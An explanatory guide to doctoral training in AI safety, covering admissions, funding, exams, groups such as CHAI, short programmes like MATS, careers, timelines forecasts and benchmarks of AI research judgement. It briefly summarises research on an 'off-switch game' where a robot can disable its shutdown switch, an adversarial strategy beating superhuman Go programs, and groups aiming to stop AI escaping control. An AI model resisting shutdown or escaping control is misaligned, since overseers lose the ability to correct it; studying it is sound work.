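# Doctoral training in AI safety: recruitment, funding and where graduates go

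## What an AI safety PhD is and who is involved

A PhD in AI safety is a research doctorate, usually in computer science, in which the student works on keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of that work is called alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that the people who build and use it actually have. At the University of California, Berkeley, a computer science student working on AI safety meets the same degree requirements as one working on databases. AI safety students differ from their classmates in their topic and professor, and often in their source of funding.

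The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US federal body, surveys each year's research doctorate graduates. Its *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities* defines a research doctorate as a degree that prepares students to make original contributions to a field and requires a dissertation (a long written account of new research) or an equivalent project. The definition excludes medical and law degrees.

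### The doctorate in North America

In the United States and Canada, applicants apply to a department. In 2022–23, UC Berkeley's *About the Program* listed a statement of purpose, a personal history, a résumé and letters of recommendation among the application materials. The department makes the offer, but it helps a great deal if a particular professor wants the student, because a professor, called the advisor, must supervise the work and usually find the money for it.

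The rules in UC Berkeley's *EECS Graduate Handbook* (2024) give a fair idea of what happens next. The Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences assigns a temporary advisor to every new student without one. The student then has two semesters to attend group meetings, try small projects and find a permanent advisor. Students who don't find one cannot continue in the programme.

The department promises doctoral students full support while they make good progress, including a stipend or salary, tuition, fees and health insurance. In the first year the money may come from a fellowship or a paid research job with a professor. After that it comes mostly from research jobs, so the student's income depends on the advisor's grants. If those grants run short, the department has limited money to bridge the gap, or the advisor may suggest extra teaching or a summer internship. The department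 warns in its handbook that either of these can slow the student's research. Students must also complete 30 hours of teaching, counted in hours per week, so one semester as a half-time teaching assistant covers 20.

Foreign students cost more. Berkeley charges them an extra fee called nonresident tuition throughout the degree, although it can waive it for three years once they reach the dissertation stage. This matters in computer science because 57.8% of the people who earned US doctorates in the field in 2024 held temporary visas, according to NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*.

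Computer science PhD students at Berkeley take two rounds of exams. The first, taken by the third semester, is an oral preliminary exam of 50 to 60 minutes with two professors in the student's research area. The pass mark is 6 out of 10, and a pass means that the examiners or their colleagues would welcome the student as a researcher. Students normally get two attempts, and failure generally ends the PhD. They also take 24 graded units of courses, some deliberately outside their specialty. The qualifying exam comes later, together with a thesis proposal. A student who passes "advances to candidacy" and has little left to do except research and the dissertation. The advisor chairs the committee that judges the dissertation.

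UC Berkeley EECS sets a target of 11 semesters, or five and a half years, for completing the PhD. That is close to the national median of 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme, which NCSES reports for people who earned computer science doctorates in 2024. Their median age was 30.4.

### Britain and continental Europe

A British doctorate is shorter than an American one and has much less coursework. The University of Oxford's *DPhil in Computer Science* (DPhil is Oxford's name for a PhD) takes three to four years, and the main deadline for an October 2027 start was 2 December 2026. Oxford holds two reviews instead of American-style exams. For the first, called "transfer", the student submits written work and is interviewed by two assessors other than the supervisor. The second, called "confirmation", works in much the same way and takes place within nine terms of admission. The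 student must submit the thesis within four years and then defend it in an oral examination.

In Britain, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, gives training grants to universities, which recruit the students. For 2026–27, UKRI's *Guidance for training grant holders* sets a minimum stipend of £21,805 a year and a fee level of £5,238. The minimum stipend was £14,553 in 2017–18. UKRI also limits the share of each year's studentships that can go to international students, so a foreign applicant may find a British place harder to fund than an American one.

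PhD places in Britain often come with a research project already chosen. Quercia (2024), *PhD studentships on Responsible AI at King's College London*, advertised two such places, one of them on formal techniques for "Constitutional AI", a way of training a model against a written set of principles. Both were at a centre for doctoral training, where a British university admits a cohort of students around a shared theme. King's runs the centre with Imperial College London, and the centre's *Training the next generation of experts* describes a four-year PhD organised in this way. The centre's *Apply Now* also offered at least four "aligned" studentships, whose holders are funded from elsewhere but take part in the centre's activities.

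In continental Europe, most doctoral students already have a master's degree. In Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland, universities and research institutes commonly hire them as employees on three- or four-year contracts, paid from a professor's existing grant. These jobs open when grant money becomes available, and the grant largely determines the topic.

The American route to a doctorate is longer than the European one, though counting only the years of the PhD exaggerates the gap, since many Europeans have spent a year or two on a master's first. Of the American computer science graduates, 70% had also earned a master's, and the median time from bachelor's degree to doctorate was eight years. The extra time gives students room to change direction. Rohin Shah started a Berkeley PhD on program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs, and moved to AI safety only in the fourth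 year, according to CHAI's *Our People*. A student on a four-year British studentship with a named project would have had a thesis due at about that point.

### What counts as an academic safety group

The group Shah joined, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), is a good example of an academic safety group, which is a university research group, led by one or more professors, that mainly studies AI safety or alignment. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded it in 2016. Russell (2023) writes in *Progress Report* that CHAI aims to turn AI research towards systems that are provably beneficial, meaning that one can show in advance that they will behave well, even in unexpected situations. CHAI is part of a larger laboratory, Berkeley AI Research, and relies on gifts from independent donors.

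CHAI lists ten faculty members, twenty doctoral students, one master's student, seven research fellows (nearly all postdocs) and thirteen interns. These figures are rough because the list is partly out of date. One professor's entry still describes a July 2018 move to Princeton as upcoming. Four of the other professors work at Cornell, Michigan or Princeton, so the centre is partly a network across universities. Students cannot apply to CHAI itself for a PhD. Emma Pierson, one of the Berkeley professors, told applicants to apply to the university and mention her name.

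Two projects by CHAI students illustrate the research. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and his advisors analysed an "off-switch game", in which a person may want to turn a robot off and the robot can disable the switch. They showed that a robot is more likely to let the person turn it off if it is unsure how valuable the possible outcomes are. Adam Gleave and co-authors found a strategy that beats existing Go programs of superhuman strength. Russell says the strategy is so silly that no human player would fall for it.

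The definition depends mostly on the words "main subject", which are hard to apply in some cases. Pieter Abbeel is on CHAI's faculty, but his research is chiefly in robotics and machine learning, and AI safety comes at the end of a long list of his interests. His robotics group would not count, although he may well advise a student whose thesis is about safety. Conversely, some of CHAI's students describe their interests as the theory of reinforcement learning (training a system by trial, error and reward) or programs that build models of the world, without mentioning safety. Nobody keeps an official register, so the sensible way to check a group is to read its recent papers and theses.

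Some others, in four countries:

- At the University of Montreal in Canada, David Krueger's group works on deep learning, alignment and AI policy, with the aim of reducing the risk of human extinction from AI systems that escape control.
- Zhijing Jin, at the University of Toronto, studies causal reasoning in language models and the safety of settings in which several of them interact.
- In London, the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI's *PhD programme* concentrates on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules that a person or a program can verify.
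- Hadfield-Menell now leads a group on alignment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the United States.
- Vincent Corruble, at Sorbonne Université in Paris, studies how people and software agents can develop safe cooperation and trust. This is a borderline case, since he belongs to a group on multi-agent systems in general.

### Postdocs and short training programmes

A postdoc is a temporary research job taken after a PhD, and it doesn't lead to another degree. The holder works with a senior researcher, publishes, and tries to become a plausible candidate for a permanent job. Karthika Mohan was a postdoc at CHAI for about four years and Erdem Biyik for about one, and both then became assistant professors. A university postdoc counts as academic employment but not as a faculty post, which is a job as a professor that normally includes the right to supervise one's own doctoral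 students.

Counting postdocs as academic jobs can greatly increase the reported share of graduates going into academia. Of the 2024 graduates in all fields who had a definite job in the United States other than a postdoc, NCSES found that 40% were going to academia, 40% to industry or business, 8% to government and 7% to nonprofits. Another 13,296 graduates had postdocs, compared with 20,469 who had other jobs. Counting all the postdocs as academic raises academia's share to about 63%. That is an upper limit, because NCSES also counts postdocs in companies, government and nonprofits.

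A short training programme is a mentored research placement of weeks or months outside any degree. MATS, the best-known example in AI safety, matches participants with an established researcher who guides a project. Owain Evans, who leads a safety research group in Berkeley, mentors people through MATS and a similar scheme called Astra, both of which offer funding and office space. CHAI's internship is another example of a short programme. People take these placements before a PhD, during one, or instead of one. A placement can lead to a paper and a recommendation letter, but it has no courses or exams, and it rarely lasts long enough to recover from a research idea that fails, whereas a doctorate has time for several failures.

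### Where graduates can go

The usual way to sort graduates is by kind of employer, or destination. Five cover nearly everyone:

- A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Google DeepMind and OpenAI are examples, and so are Anthropic, Meta and xAI.
- Other companies are all the rest of private business, such as Waymo, which makes self-driving cars.
- Among nonprofits, METR tests what advanced AI models are able to do, and FAR.AI does safety research.
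- Government includes public bodies with technical staff of their own, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities.
- Universities employ both postdocs and faculty. MIT is an example.

Official US statistics from NCSES use a coarser scheme that groups all for-profit employers and self-employment under "industry or business", so they can't be used to count the graduates who went to frontier labs. Knowing a graduate's employer is also not enough to tell what they work on. CHAI lists two recent graduates at OpenAI but names a team, model safety, for only one of them.

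### Who has a stake in the outcome

The student has the most to lose, because they spend five or six years on a stipend well below what a company would pay. In return, they hope to gain research skills, a reputation in the field and a choice of jobs.

Advisors rely on their students to carry out research. CHAI's student researchers published 32 papers in the twelve months to April 2023. Advisors invest time and grant money in students, most heavily in the early years when a student is still learning, and recoup that investment late in the degree if the student stays. The UC Berkeley EECS handbook allows students to change advisors but warns that leaving someone who has invested in them can be awkward.

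Universities need doctoral students for teaching as well as research. Berkeley's computer science division has a little over 50 professors for more than 1,800 undergraduates, and about 225 graduate students help with the teaching. A university also benefits when its graduates become professors elsewhere, which is one reason departments have traditionally preferred that outcome.

Funders have different goals. A public body such as UKRI wants trained researchers for the country and makes universities keep records on every student it pays for. A donor who funds AI safety specifically will care whether the graduate is still working on it five years later, which can't be known from the degree alone.

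Employers get people whose training someone else paid for, and can hire them before they finish the degree. Lawrence Chan had gone to work at METR by January 2023 while still a doctoral student at Berkeley, according to CHAI. Such a move can suit both the student and the employer well. The advisor loses a trained researcher when the student is most productive, and whether the funder should mind depends on the new job.

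## Deciding whether to start a PhD

A person with a technical degree who wants to do AI safety research can start in four main ways: a PhD, a job as a research engineer, a short training programme such as MATS, or independent research. Research engineers build and run experiments at a company or nonprofit, mostly on questions that a more senior colleague chose. Independent researchers pick their own topics and live on grants or savings. People often do several of these in turn, and their options are usually limited because most applicants for the jobs, the programmes and the good PhD places are rejected.

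### The case for a PhD

*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, 2024) makes the fullest case for the doctorate. It is written in the voice of Adam Gleave, one of the Berkeley students behind the attack on Go programs. Gleave thinks AI safety is short of research leads, meaning people who come up with research ideas, throw out the bad ones and decide what to do when results arrive, and that a PhD has a better record of producing them than most alternatives. But in Gleave's view, most people who contribute to AI safety shouldn't do a PhD, and anyone who mainly wants to be good at running experiments will learn faster as an engineer on a strong team.

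The argument is that a mentor can give feedback faster than experiments can. Testing an idea can take six months, so a person working alone finds out only about twice a year whether an idea was good. An experienced mentor can often tell immediately, so a student who brings one idea a week gets about 26 judgments, with reasons, in those six months. These judgments are predictions and can be wrong. But the student gradually learns to predict what the advisor will say, then what other professors, postdocs and senior students will say, and eventually starts to disagree with them for good reasons. This skill of generating and judging research ideas is usually called "research taste".

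A doctorate offers three to five years of more or less guaranteed funding, which is long enough to try two or more risky lines of work. Advisors want their students to publish and get good jobs, because their students' success reflects on them. Students also have to write papers that convince machine learning researchers who may not care about safety.

Gleave finds the alternatives weaker for this purpose. Managers at companies often set the research agenda, so engineers get little practice at choosing. Safety nonprofits often have fixed agendas too, and their staff may be too junior to teach much. Independent researchers can choose their own topics, but most lack a mentor, and Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week. Lacking a mentor matters less in fields with quick experiments, such as mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside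 neural networks.

Gleave adds that most research leads at companies have PhDs. This is weak evidence that a PhD helps, because people who would have done well anyway may have been more likely to get one.

A PhD trains students to predict whether a project will work, but Gleave admits that it does very little to teach them to judge whether the result would matter for safety. Students have to learn that from colleagues who care about the question, or from workshops and internships if their department has none.

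### Objections and replies

*Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* argues against starting one. Its author started a doctorate in technical AI safety in Germany, became unhappy and unproductive, and left.

One complaint is that doctoral students learn slowly. They may get only one meeting a week with a supervisor who isn't an expert in their topic, and they wait months or years to find out whether anyone will publish or use their work. Gleave and the German author seem to disagree about this because they are describing different kinds of feedback. Gleave means a mentor's reaction to an idea, while the German author means what happens to a finished paper. Both agree that the quality of the mentor matters most. Gleave says that engineering work at a top safety nonprofit is probably better than a PhD at a low-ranked university where nobody works on safety.

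A reader of Gleave's essay went further, arguing that many PhDs teach bad methods and obscure writing, and sometimes reward fraud. The reader wrote that almost any other job would be better preparation for research than working under an advisor like that. Gleave agreed that students should avoid such advisors but rejected the conclusion. Even a mediocre group will drill its students in comparing results with a sensible baseline, repeating runs with different random seeds and reporting uncertainty, which Gleave often finds missing from safety research by people without that training. Most of the students Gleave knew who had flawed advisors still became fine researchers, though Gleave concedes that selection during admissions may explain much of this.

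Nobody in this debate denies that a PhD is stressful. Students work alone on hard problems, reviewers reject good papers for poor reasons, and a rival can publish the same result first. Gleave's impression is that independent researchers and staff at some nonprofits fare about as badly, while people in more structured jobs do better. So someone worried about their mental health has a reason to prefer an engineering job to a PhD, but little reason to prefer independent research.

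Universities also lack the computing power to train the largest models, and academics usually can't look inside the best commercial ones. When a reader asked how much this matters, the German author called it a medium-sized problem. Academics can show that an idea works on a small model, but then need someone with a bigger budget to take it up. In *Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)?*, Bhalgat (2025), a doctoral student in computer vision at Oxford, thinks a PhD is the slow path in fields such as video generation, where progress depends on scale, and that a large model may solve a student's problem before the student graduates. Bhalgat considers safety, evaluation and theory better suited to a doctorate, because they need less computing power and their questions last longer.

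The last big objection is that machine learning employers don't ask for a PhD. The German author points out that the leads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. Bhalgat adds that in fields that depend on scale, three or four years as a research engineer often teaches more relevant things than a four-year PhD. A master's or even a bachelor's can be enough for that job, and it pays far better. This is a good argument against doing a PhD for the certificate. It is weaker against Gleave's case, which is about skills, and it doesn't apply to every employer. Universities require a PhD for professors, and government agencies tend to care about credentials more than start-ups do.

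The German author also argues that taking a PhD place can increase the number of safety researchers, because the place might otherwise have gone to someone with no interest in the subject. Taking a job at a safety organisation may only change who gets hired, since the organisation would usually have found another applicant who cares about safety.

### What short programmes lead to

The organisations that run short programmes publish some results, and these are encouraging until one looks at who is in the count.

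Before its summer 2026 programme, MATS reported that it had trained 446 fellows and that about 80% of alumni worked in AI safety or security. According to a second MATS announcement, the 80% refers to people who finished before 2025, so it excludes the most recent fellows, who have had the least time to find work.

A retrospective by MATS covers the 36 people who stayed on for an extension in 2024. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety. As of December 2024, 33% were doing independent research, 22% were in a PhD, 6% had jobs at technical safety organisations and 17% had not found employment. The first three shares add up to 61%, which suggests that most of those working full-time on AI safety were independent researchers or doctoral students. In this group, more people went on to a PhD than to a job at a technical safety organisation.

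Some alumni leave AI safety. In a 2024 study of its early cohorts, MATS listed three who were working on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful).

In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 of the 123 respondents credited the programme with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. An unsigned analysis of the survey treats its results as an upper bound because successful alumni were more likely to reply. Its employment table is hard to believe, since it puts all 18 respondents from one cohort at frontier labs. The same page reports that about 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in summer 2026, so those admitted would probably have done well elsewhere too.

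Anthropic runs a four-month fellows programme that doesn't require a PhD, published papers or earlier experience in machine learning. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Over 65% have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of those in past cohorts later joined Anthropic to work full-time on safety. In an earlier advertisement, for applications due in January 2026, Anthropic reported that over 80% of previous fellows had produced papers. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that the programme got worse. Papers can be produced without being published, and recent fellows have had less time to publish. The first cohort also had only 10 to 15 people, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (2026), so a couple of papers would have changed its percentage substantially.

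OpenAI's equivalent is too new to judge. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot safety fellowship that runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 and puts research ability ahead of credentials. Fellows get a mentor, a stipend and computing support, but no access to OpenAI's internal systems.

These programmes last from ten weeks to about five months, so even successful fellows have to find a next step. Independent researchers do not belong to an organisation that could count them.

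### Applying before deciding

*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, an essay from late 2024, argues that junior researchers should often apply even if they doubt that they want a PhD. The author had finished a safety research programme and seen many others finish one with no firm plan. Applying takes between a few days and a few weeks and costs about $80 per university. Most of the work goes into the recommendation letters and the first statement of purpose, so further applications take less. One reader who tailored each application, however, thought the extra effort was worthwhile.

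Applying gives people the option of a PhD without committing them to it. Universities admit students most of a year before they start, and an applicant can still turn the place down in September. Students who start can also leave before finishing. The author also considers a PhD much more stable than a string of short grants for independent work, with about as much freedom. A PhD is a poor choice for people who have tried research and disliked it, and some strong engineers will do more good in other roles. A PhD at a weaker programme may offer little more than funding and freedom.

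Leaving a PhD early may upset the advisor, and advisors who lose several safety-minded students this way may become less willing to take on another. Before starting the PhD, the German author sensibly decided to reconsider it later, and says this early commitment made it easier to leave.

### Timelines

Someone who applies in December 2026 will start in autumn 2027 and finish a five-year PhD around 2032. Gleave conceded in 2024 that the degree looks unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI within five years, because becoming a research lead takes about that long. Some well-known forecasters now expect transformative AI in much less than five years.

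Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. They all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive during 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. A student who starts a PhD in autumn 2027 would have finished one term by the end of that year.

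Their main evidence is an estimate by the nonprofit METR that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this they calculate that AI alone is speeding progress up 1.7 times. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that happening by November 2026 below 4%. They extended the recent trends in several ways and got dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. These methods aren't independent, since several start from the same METR estimate. The authors also say they published quickly and may have made errors.

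The group has also changed its mind several times this year. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported almost no change, and the big revision followed in November. It would be unwise to plan five years around any one of these dates, but also unwise to ignore them, because the evidence behind the latest one is about what is happening inside a leading lab now.

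The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown in AI development, although its authors badly want one. If governments or companies did slow down, human safety researchers would have more years to be useful, and people who had trained in the meantime would be valuable. Starting a PhD is therefore partly a bet that the forecast is wrong or that somebody responds to it by slowing down.

In early 2023 a careers adviser argued that AI timelines should hardly affect the choice. The adviser used a public forecasting site's estimates of a 41% chance that human-level AI was more than six years away and a 9% chance that it already existed. The adviser assumed that a student does nothing useful for six years and that no work counts once such AI arrives. With the 9% excluded, the student would keep 41/91, or 45%, of the value of a career. A PhD would then be worthwhile if it made later work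 a bit more than twice as valuable, and how well a person suits research can easily make a bigger difference than that. A critic replied that shorter timelines should still mean a person needs to be better suited to research to justify a PhD.

The critic's point is much stronger now. By the same arithmetic, someone who thought there was only a 15% chance that human research would still matter after 2032 would need the degree to make their later work nearly seven times as valuable. It is hard to believe that any PhD does that. But the arithmetic leaves out the research that doctoral students produce during the degree.

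### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are invented and serve only to illustrate the trade-off. Let T be the number of years, counted from the start of the degree, during which human safety research remains useful. A person who goes straight into safety work produces one unit a year, so T units in all. A doctoral student produces a units a year for five years, and then m units a year:

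5a + m(T − 5)

Setting this equal to T gives the break-even point, the number of years after which the PhD comes out ahead:

T = 5(m − a) / (m − 1)

Suppose that the degree makes a researcher 50% more productive afterwards, so m = 1.5. If the student is 60% as productive as the direct worker during the degree (a = 0.6), break-even comes at nine years. If the student is 90% as productive, it comes at six. For someone who starts in autumn 2027, that is the difference between 2036 and 2033. Other values give these break-even points, in years:

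| | m = 1.2 | m = 1.5 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.3 | 22.5 | 12 | 8.5 |
| a = 0.6 | 15 | 9 | 7 |
| a = 0.9 | 7.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

Doing more safety research during the degree can therefore be worth as much as having several more years before human research stops being useful. If that happens in less than five years (T < 5), only the research done during the degree counts, because the student never reaches the more productive years after it. If it happened after two years, a student producing 0.6 units of research a year would have produced 0.8 units less than the direct worker, and a student producing 0.9 would have produced only 0.2 less. A student who can leave early for more productive work can reduce the loss further.

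The model weights every year equally, so someone who thinks that work done just before the arrival of very capable AI matters most should lean further towards direct work than the table suggests. The model also assumes that the person doing direct work has a job. For someone whose alternative to a PhD is unfunded independent research with no mentor, a may well be above one, in which case the PhD is the better choice at any T.

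Applicants have some control over how much of their PhD goes to safety research. The share is higher in a group where the advisor's own projects are about safety, and lower where the student spends two years taking courses and working on a robotics project to meet the terms of someone else's grant. British doctorates have an advantage here because they require little coursework, provided that the named project is a good one.

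### Whether research judgement keeps its value

The value of m depends on whether anyone will still need the skill that a PhD teaches. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of that skill directly by giving AI models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every attempt, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent and limits, and the best human attempt on each problem served as the standard.

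Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it reached the same score in less than half the computing time. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Efficiency among the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results, regardless of time taken, has doubled only about every 15 months and shows no acceleration.

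This is evidence against the idea that taste in experiments will stay a scarce human skill until 2032. The best-known weakness the study found in the models is that none of the 540 model solutions examined contained a truly new component. However, none of the human experts' solutions did either, so invention doesn't distinguish people from models on problems of this size.

For now, the strongest experts are better than AI models at judging whether a result is real. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, these experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Repeating experiments is one of the habits that Gleave says a PhD will drill into anyone, though developers could probably train a model to do it too.

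Models also do worse without a clear score to aim at. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the human standard. The drop could be due to chance because there were only four problems, and the comparison disadvantages the model because the human experts could see their scores.

TasteVal doesn't measure the choice of problem, which is the part of research taste that a research lead needs most. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer by testing whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model tested, Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. The correct answers were the experienced researchers' opinions after discussion, so the test can't show who would have picked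 the projects that succeed.

On this evidence, the skill of designing experiments for a problem someone else has defined, which is a large part of what junior doctoral students do, will stop being scarce first. The ability to decide which problems matter for safety will probably stay valuable for longer, but by Gleave's own account an ordinary PhD hardly teaches it. A student who wants to learn it needs an advisor and colleagues who constantly argue about which problems matter.

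## How safety groups recruit and supervise doctoral students

Doctoral applicants in AI safety look for a particular advisor, who may not be taking students in a given year. They therefore have to look for an advisor before choosing a university. Most American application deadlines fall in December for a start the following autumn, so it helps to begin looking in the summer.

### Finding an advisor

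80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, publishes a list called *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety*. It includes Ellie Pavlick at Brown, Martin Wattenberg at Harvard and Jacob Andreas at MIT, who are better known for studying how language models work than for leading groups dedicated to safety. The wider list helps applicants because there are few dedicated safety groups and each takes few students. A reader of *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* recommended the Arkose database of professors, which applicants can filter for PhD openings.

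When another reader of that essay ranked twelve universities, its author replied that it is better to think about advisors first, though the surroundings matter too. Berkeley has historically had the most people thinking about existential safety, and the author also rated Boston and Toronto highly.

An advisor's availability can change from year to year. David Krueger in Montreal is on leave from the university for 2026 and isn't accepting new students. Gauthier Gidel, also in Montreal, hires a few students each year, according to *Prospective Students*. At the University of California, San Diego, PEARLS Lab's *Join* advertised one PhD place, for work on agents that act in a physical or simulated world.

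### Whether to write first

Advisors differ on whether applicants should email them, so applicants need to check each one's instructions. On the home page *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, the MIT advisor asks prospective students not to email, because it is impossible to answer everyone fairly. They fill in an interest form instead, and Hadfield-Menell typically can't meet them outside the admissions process. David Bau, who studies interpretability at Northeastern University in Boston, accepts email but can't reply to everyone. Applicants to the Bau Lab put "Prospective Student" in the subject line and attach a CV and links to their papers. Nicolas Papernot's CleverHans Lab in Toronto, which works on the security and privacy of machine learning, can't answer everyone either and refers applicants to written instructions. A machine learning group at ISTA, a research institute in Austria, asks applicants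 not to contact it in advance, because the institute's graduate school handles admissions.

Some universities, including ISTA and Stanford, admit students by committee, so a friendly exchange with a professor can't secure a place. Stanford Trustworthy AI Research's *Interested in working with me?* suggests that naming the professor in the application may still help. Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, who runs PEARLS Lab in San Diego, will see only the applications that mention the name Ammanabrolu. Applicants to Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, name the professor they want in a separate form called a supervision request, which Eva Portelance describes in *Prospective Students*.

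According to one reader of the essay on applying, the advisor's opinion almost entirely decides who gets a grant-funded PhD place in Britain, while centres for doctoral training give more weight to grades. The first email to an advisor is therefore practically part of the application for a grant-funded place.

Julian McAuley, who does machine learning in San Diego but doesn't lead a safety group, gives the most useful advice on when to email a potential supervisor. In *Advice to Prospective Students*, McAuley promises to read emails but warns applicants not to expect a reply unless they have published in the same area, worked with one of McAuley's collaborators or won a competitive fellowship.

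### Letters, statement and interview

Recommendation letters take the longest to arrange. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* advises applicants to approach three referees at once, have substitutes in mind, and fill in enough of each form for the university to send requests to the referees. The best referees are established researchers who have mentored the applicant on a research project. One commenter suggested giving each referee notes on specific things the applicant did while working with them, or even a rough draft of the letter. Applicants who write several drafts should make sure they don't all sound alike. Another commenter once applied in two weeks and received an offer, so applicants who start late still have a chance.

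The statement of purpose describes the applicant's interests and past work and names possible advisors. Elliot Creager, who leads a machine learning lab at the University of Waterloo in Canada, asks for a more specific statement in *join the lab*. Applicants should read a few of Creager's papers, then write a statement of interest showing where their research interests overlap with the lab's themes. This tests whether they understood the papers well enough to propose a next experiment rather than just paraphrase the abstracts. The essay on applying also recommends asking a language model to point out the obvious flaws in an application.

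McAuley starts reading applications in early to mid-January. ISTA's deadline is also in January. It interviews applicants in February or March and sends offers in March or April for a September start. American universities commonly give applicants until 15 April to accept a funded offer. Interviews usually focus on one past project, including what the applicant personally did, what went wrong and what they would try next.

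Before accepting, applicants should talk to the advisor's current students without the advisor present, and if possible to someone who left the group. Applicants who may not take up the place in September should tell the advisor, as the essay recommends, so that the advisor can plan for it and is less likely to feel misled.

### How much research experience applicants need

The formal requirements for applicants are light. Bau asks for links to papers that represent the applicant's interests, and Creager asks for a statement. Papernot requires earlier publications at leading conferences only from postdocs. ISTA accepts people with only a bachelor's degree, and Waterloo admits exceptional students to the PhD without a master's. But *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* warns that machine learning programmes have become so competitive that people without clear evidence of research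 ability and strong recommendation letters may struggle to get into a good one.

The entries for CHAI's twenty doctoral students give examples of that evidence. Most mention research before the PhD, but often on another subject. Aly Lidayan had worked on neuroscience and then on self-driving cars, and Bhaskar Mishra on game theory and statistical learning. At least six students had done a safety placement or a closely related project. Four of these had been CHAI interns, Jiahai Feng had worked on mechanistic interpretability, and Rachel Freedman had adapted an algorithm for matching kidney donors so that it reflected people's moral judgments. The entries are short and may leave out other projects, but they suggest that some research experience is close to a requirement, and that an earlier paper on safety helps, though many successful applicants don't have one.

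### The CHAI internship

CHAI's internship lets people gain research experience inside a safety group before they apply for a PhD. *CHAI internship applications are open due Nov 13* describes selection for the round that closed in November 2023. Applicants sent a CV, an academic transcript and either a cover letter or a research proposal. CHAI screened them on motivation, research potential, grades, experience and programming ability, and gave those who passed an online programming test. Mentors then interviewed the applicants who interested them, and an applicant with offers from several mentors could choose between them. Experience of machine learning research was a strong advantage but not a requirement.

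Interns work for 12 to 16 weeks, and most join a project that a mentor already has in mind. *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities* lists pay of $5,000 a month in Berkeley or $3,500 for remote work, the same as in 2023, and says that most projects lead to a first-author workshop paper. The deadline for 2026 was 5 October 2025. An intern who started in spring 2026 could have had a paper and a recommendation letter in time for the PhD deadlines in December. CHAI (2024) also offered a policy internship, in which each intern led a research project with a mentor's advice and was expected to publish it.

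The programming test probably matters less than applicants fear. MATS uses a similar test, and the average applicant scores 540 out of 600, according to one applicant's account in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025). The writer says many mentors give the score little weight, so MATS rejects most applicants with full marks, and the writer knew people who got in with 500 or even 480.

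At least four of the twenty doctoral students were interns first. Erik Jenner was a master's student in Amsterdam when he interned at CHAI, where he worked with Adam Gleave on reward functions, the formulas that define success for an AI system. He started a Berkeley PhD under Stuart Russell in 2022, continued to work on reward functions, and later helped to mentor an intern, Leon Lang. The other three former interns are Johannes Treutlein, Julian Yocum and Michelle Li. Micah Carroll has also worked at CHAI, though it isn't clear from his entry when or in what role.

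Most of the more than fifty former interns CHAI lists went somewhere other than Berkeley, so it would be a mistake to conclude that an intern has a one-in-five chance of a place there. Pavel Czempin was a master's student in Munich during a first internship, then started a PhD at the University of Southern California and came back to CHAI as an intern. Others were already doctoral students at other universities. The mentors also choose people who look promising, so some of the four at Berkeley might have got in without the internship.

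Interns spend most of their time with junior researchers. Of the ten mentors CHAI profiled for a recent round, at least six were doctoral students, two were postdocs and none was a professor. Yocum, the former intern, was one of the ten. A doctoral student may well be a better day-to-day mentor than a busy professor, but admissions committees give less weight to a doctoral student's letter. An intern who wants a letter from a professor therefore needs a professor to see the work.

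### People without contacts

This system favours applicants who already know established researchers, whose letters count most. Students at a few universities meet many more of these researchers. Six of CHAI's twenty doctoral students had studied at MIT. Yocum's advisor there was Hadfield-Menell, who had been a doctoral student at CHAI. This doesn't imply favouritism, because a professor can judge a stranger only roughly from a transcript but can trust a former student's opinion of someone that student supervised for two years.

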